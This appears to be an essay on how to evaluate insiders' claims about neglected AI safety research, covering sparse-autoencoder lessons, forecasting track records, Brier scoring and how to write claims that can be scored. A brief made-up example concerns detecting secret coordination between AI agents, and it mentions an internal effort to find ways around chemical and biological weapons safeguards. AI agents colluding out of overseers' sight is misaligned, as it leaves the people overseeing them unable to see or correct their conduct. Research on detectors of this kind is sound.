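Google DeepMind's team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders and later concluded that it had made "significant tactical errors". The team had mostly measured how closely the technique could reproduce a model's internal activity using few parts, but didn't know what a good score would mean in practice. It learned far more from trying the technique on specific tasks. For example, the team had expected a classifier built from these parts to work better on unfamiliar data, but this mostly proved false.

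The team then made sparse autoencoders a lower priority because they didn't seem useful enough to justify the field's investment in them. It still considered them powerful for discovering unexpected things inside models. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) likewise calls them a valuable tool, so the disagreement is more about how much effort they deserve than whether they work.

A critic had identified the measurement problem three years earlier. Hendrycks and Woodside's list of criticisms of transparency research included that progress must be measurable and that the area had no metrics. An interviewer who asked only interpretability researchers what their field lacked might not have heard this in 2022. But the list also contained more than a dozen other criticisms, and nobody could have known at the time which ones the field would come to accept.

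People may also remember their successes better than their failures. Critch recalled becoming convinced in 2011 that deep learning would take off and create a need for alignment research, which other AI researchers called premature. In 2020, Critch had a similar feeling about research on interactions between many people and many AI systems. The 2011 judgement was impressive, but one remembered success doesn't show how often such feelings are right. An interviewer could ask the insider for two gaps they named years ago that turned out not to matter.

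### Does skill at forecasting progress help?

Forecasts of AI progress are much easier to score than claims about gaps. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of results. Superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting geopolitical events, and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. Company leaders slightly overestimated it.

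Some of the errors were large. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but Todd estimated that they had reached $100 billion by July. Todd had predicted that models would score 32% on FrontierMath, a difficult mathematics test, by the end of the year, but they reached 94% by September.

This supports asking insiders what AI systems will soon be able to do, since knowledge of the field seems to have helped more than general forecasting skill. But the evidence covers only one period of unusually fast progress, when someone who always predicts rapid progress would have done well without knowing much. Company leaders also have commercial reasons to sound optimistic.

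Japan's government has a much longer record, having run large Delphi surveys on the future of science and technology about every five years since 1971. Later checks found that roughly two-thirds of the developments listed in the early surveys had happened at least in part. That is a respectable share, but assessors could be generous about what counted as "in part", and some developments may have happened long after the experts expected them.

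The larger problem for someone looking for gaps is that these checks cover only the topics a survey listed. Every listed topic could come true even if the survey had left out the most important technology of the next 20 years.

Forecasting skill helps an informant judge when a gap will matter. If an informant expects AI systems to gain a dangerous ability in 2031 but they gain it in 2028, research that seemed premature will start three years late. Since even experts have expected slower progress than occurred, an interviewer could ask, "What would you fund now if this arrived in half the time you expect?" But an informant can know that an ability is coming without knowing how many people are preparing for it or whether their research would help.

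Forecasters can also learn from their mistakes because someone eventually scores their forecasts. Todd found, for instance, that a reader would have done fairly well by assuming that what company leaders predicted within six months would take six to 18 months. Working out a similar correction for claims about gaps would require a record of how past claims turned out.

### Writing a claim that someone can score

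The evidence from AI safety amounts to 10 scores by one person, 12 sets of ratings by two people and 17 interviews that didn't ask for forecasts about research gaps. The successful judgements are encouraging, especially those about which topics would grow, but there are far too few to estimate how often insiders are right. They also come from well-known people whose claims may have influenced the outcome.

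Future studies could do better by recording claims that can be scored later. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) is a useful model. In February 2026, the company set a goal of building an internal method for finding ways around its safeguards against chemical and biological weapons. By 1 January 2027, the method had to do at least as well as everyone in its public bug bounty programme combined. Anthropic expressed "moderate confidence" and said that the result would be judged from a report comparing the two sets of findings. It recorded the goal as completed on 6 October.

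Anthropic's goal had a test, a deadline and a published outcome, which almost no claim about neglected research has. It would have been better with a numerical probability, and with an outside judge, since Anthropic itself decided that it had met the goal. The goal also concerned the company's own work, which is easier to predict than a whole field's.

For a research gap, an informant could make three separate statements. This made-up example is about detecting secret coordination between AI agents:

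- **Work today:** "Eight people spend at least half their time on this."
- **Work later:** "Unless a funder starts a programme for it, there is a 70% chance that fewer than 20 people will do so in December 2028."
- **Value:** "If five researchers get two years of funding, there is a 40% chance that they will build a detector that catches at least half of the planted cases, with false alarms in under 1% of ordinary ones."

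The researcher can check immediately how many people work on the topic. The forecast about later work no longer counts if a funder starts a programme, because the funder's response could make a good forecast look wrong. The researcher scores the statement about value only if someone pays for the work. The researcher should also write down what counts as working on the topic, with a few borderline examples, and name someone with no stake in the result to judge it.

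A common way to score such forecasts is the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. A 70% forecast scores 0.09 if the event happens (0.3²) and 0.49 if it doesn't (0.7²), and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25.

Showing skill takes many forecasts, because someone guessing at random on 20 yes-or-no questions would get at least 14 right about 6% of the time. Twenty interviewees who each make three forecasts would produce 60, but these would amount to fewer than 60 independent tests because one surprising advance in AI could affect many of them at once. The researcher should also ask for forecasts about a few topics that nobody called neglected. If those topics attract new researchers as quickly as the ones interviewees called neglected, the interviewees' choices did little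 to predict where researchers would go.

None of this shows what unfunded research would have achieved. A funder with 20 similarly promising gaps and money for ten could pick ten by lottery, then compare the two groups after three years. Some of the unfunded ten would probably get money elsewhere, and judging the results would again require expert opinion. But the two groups would differ at the start only by chance.
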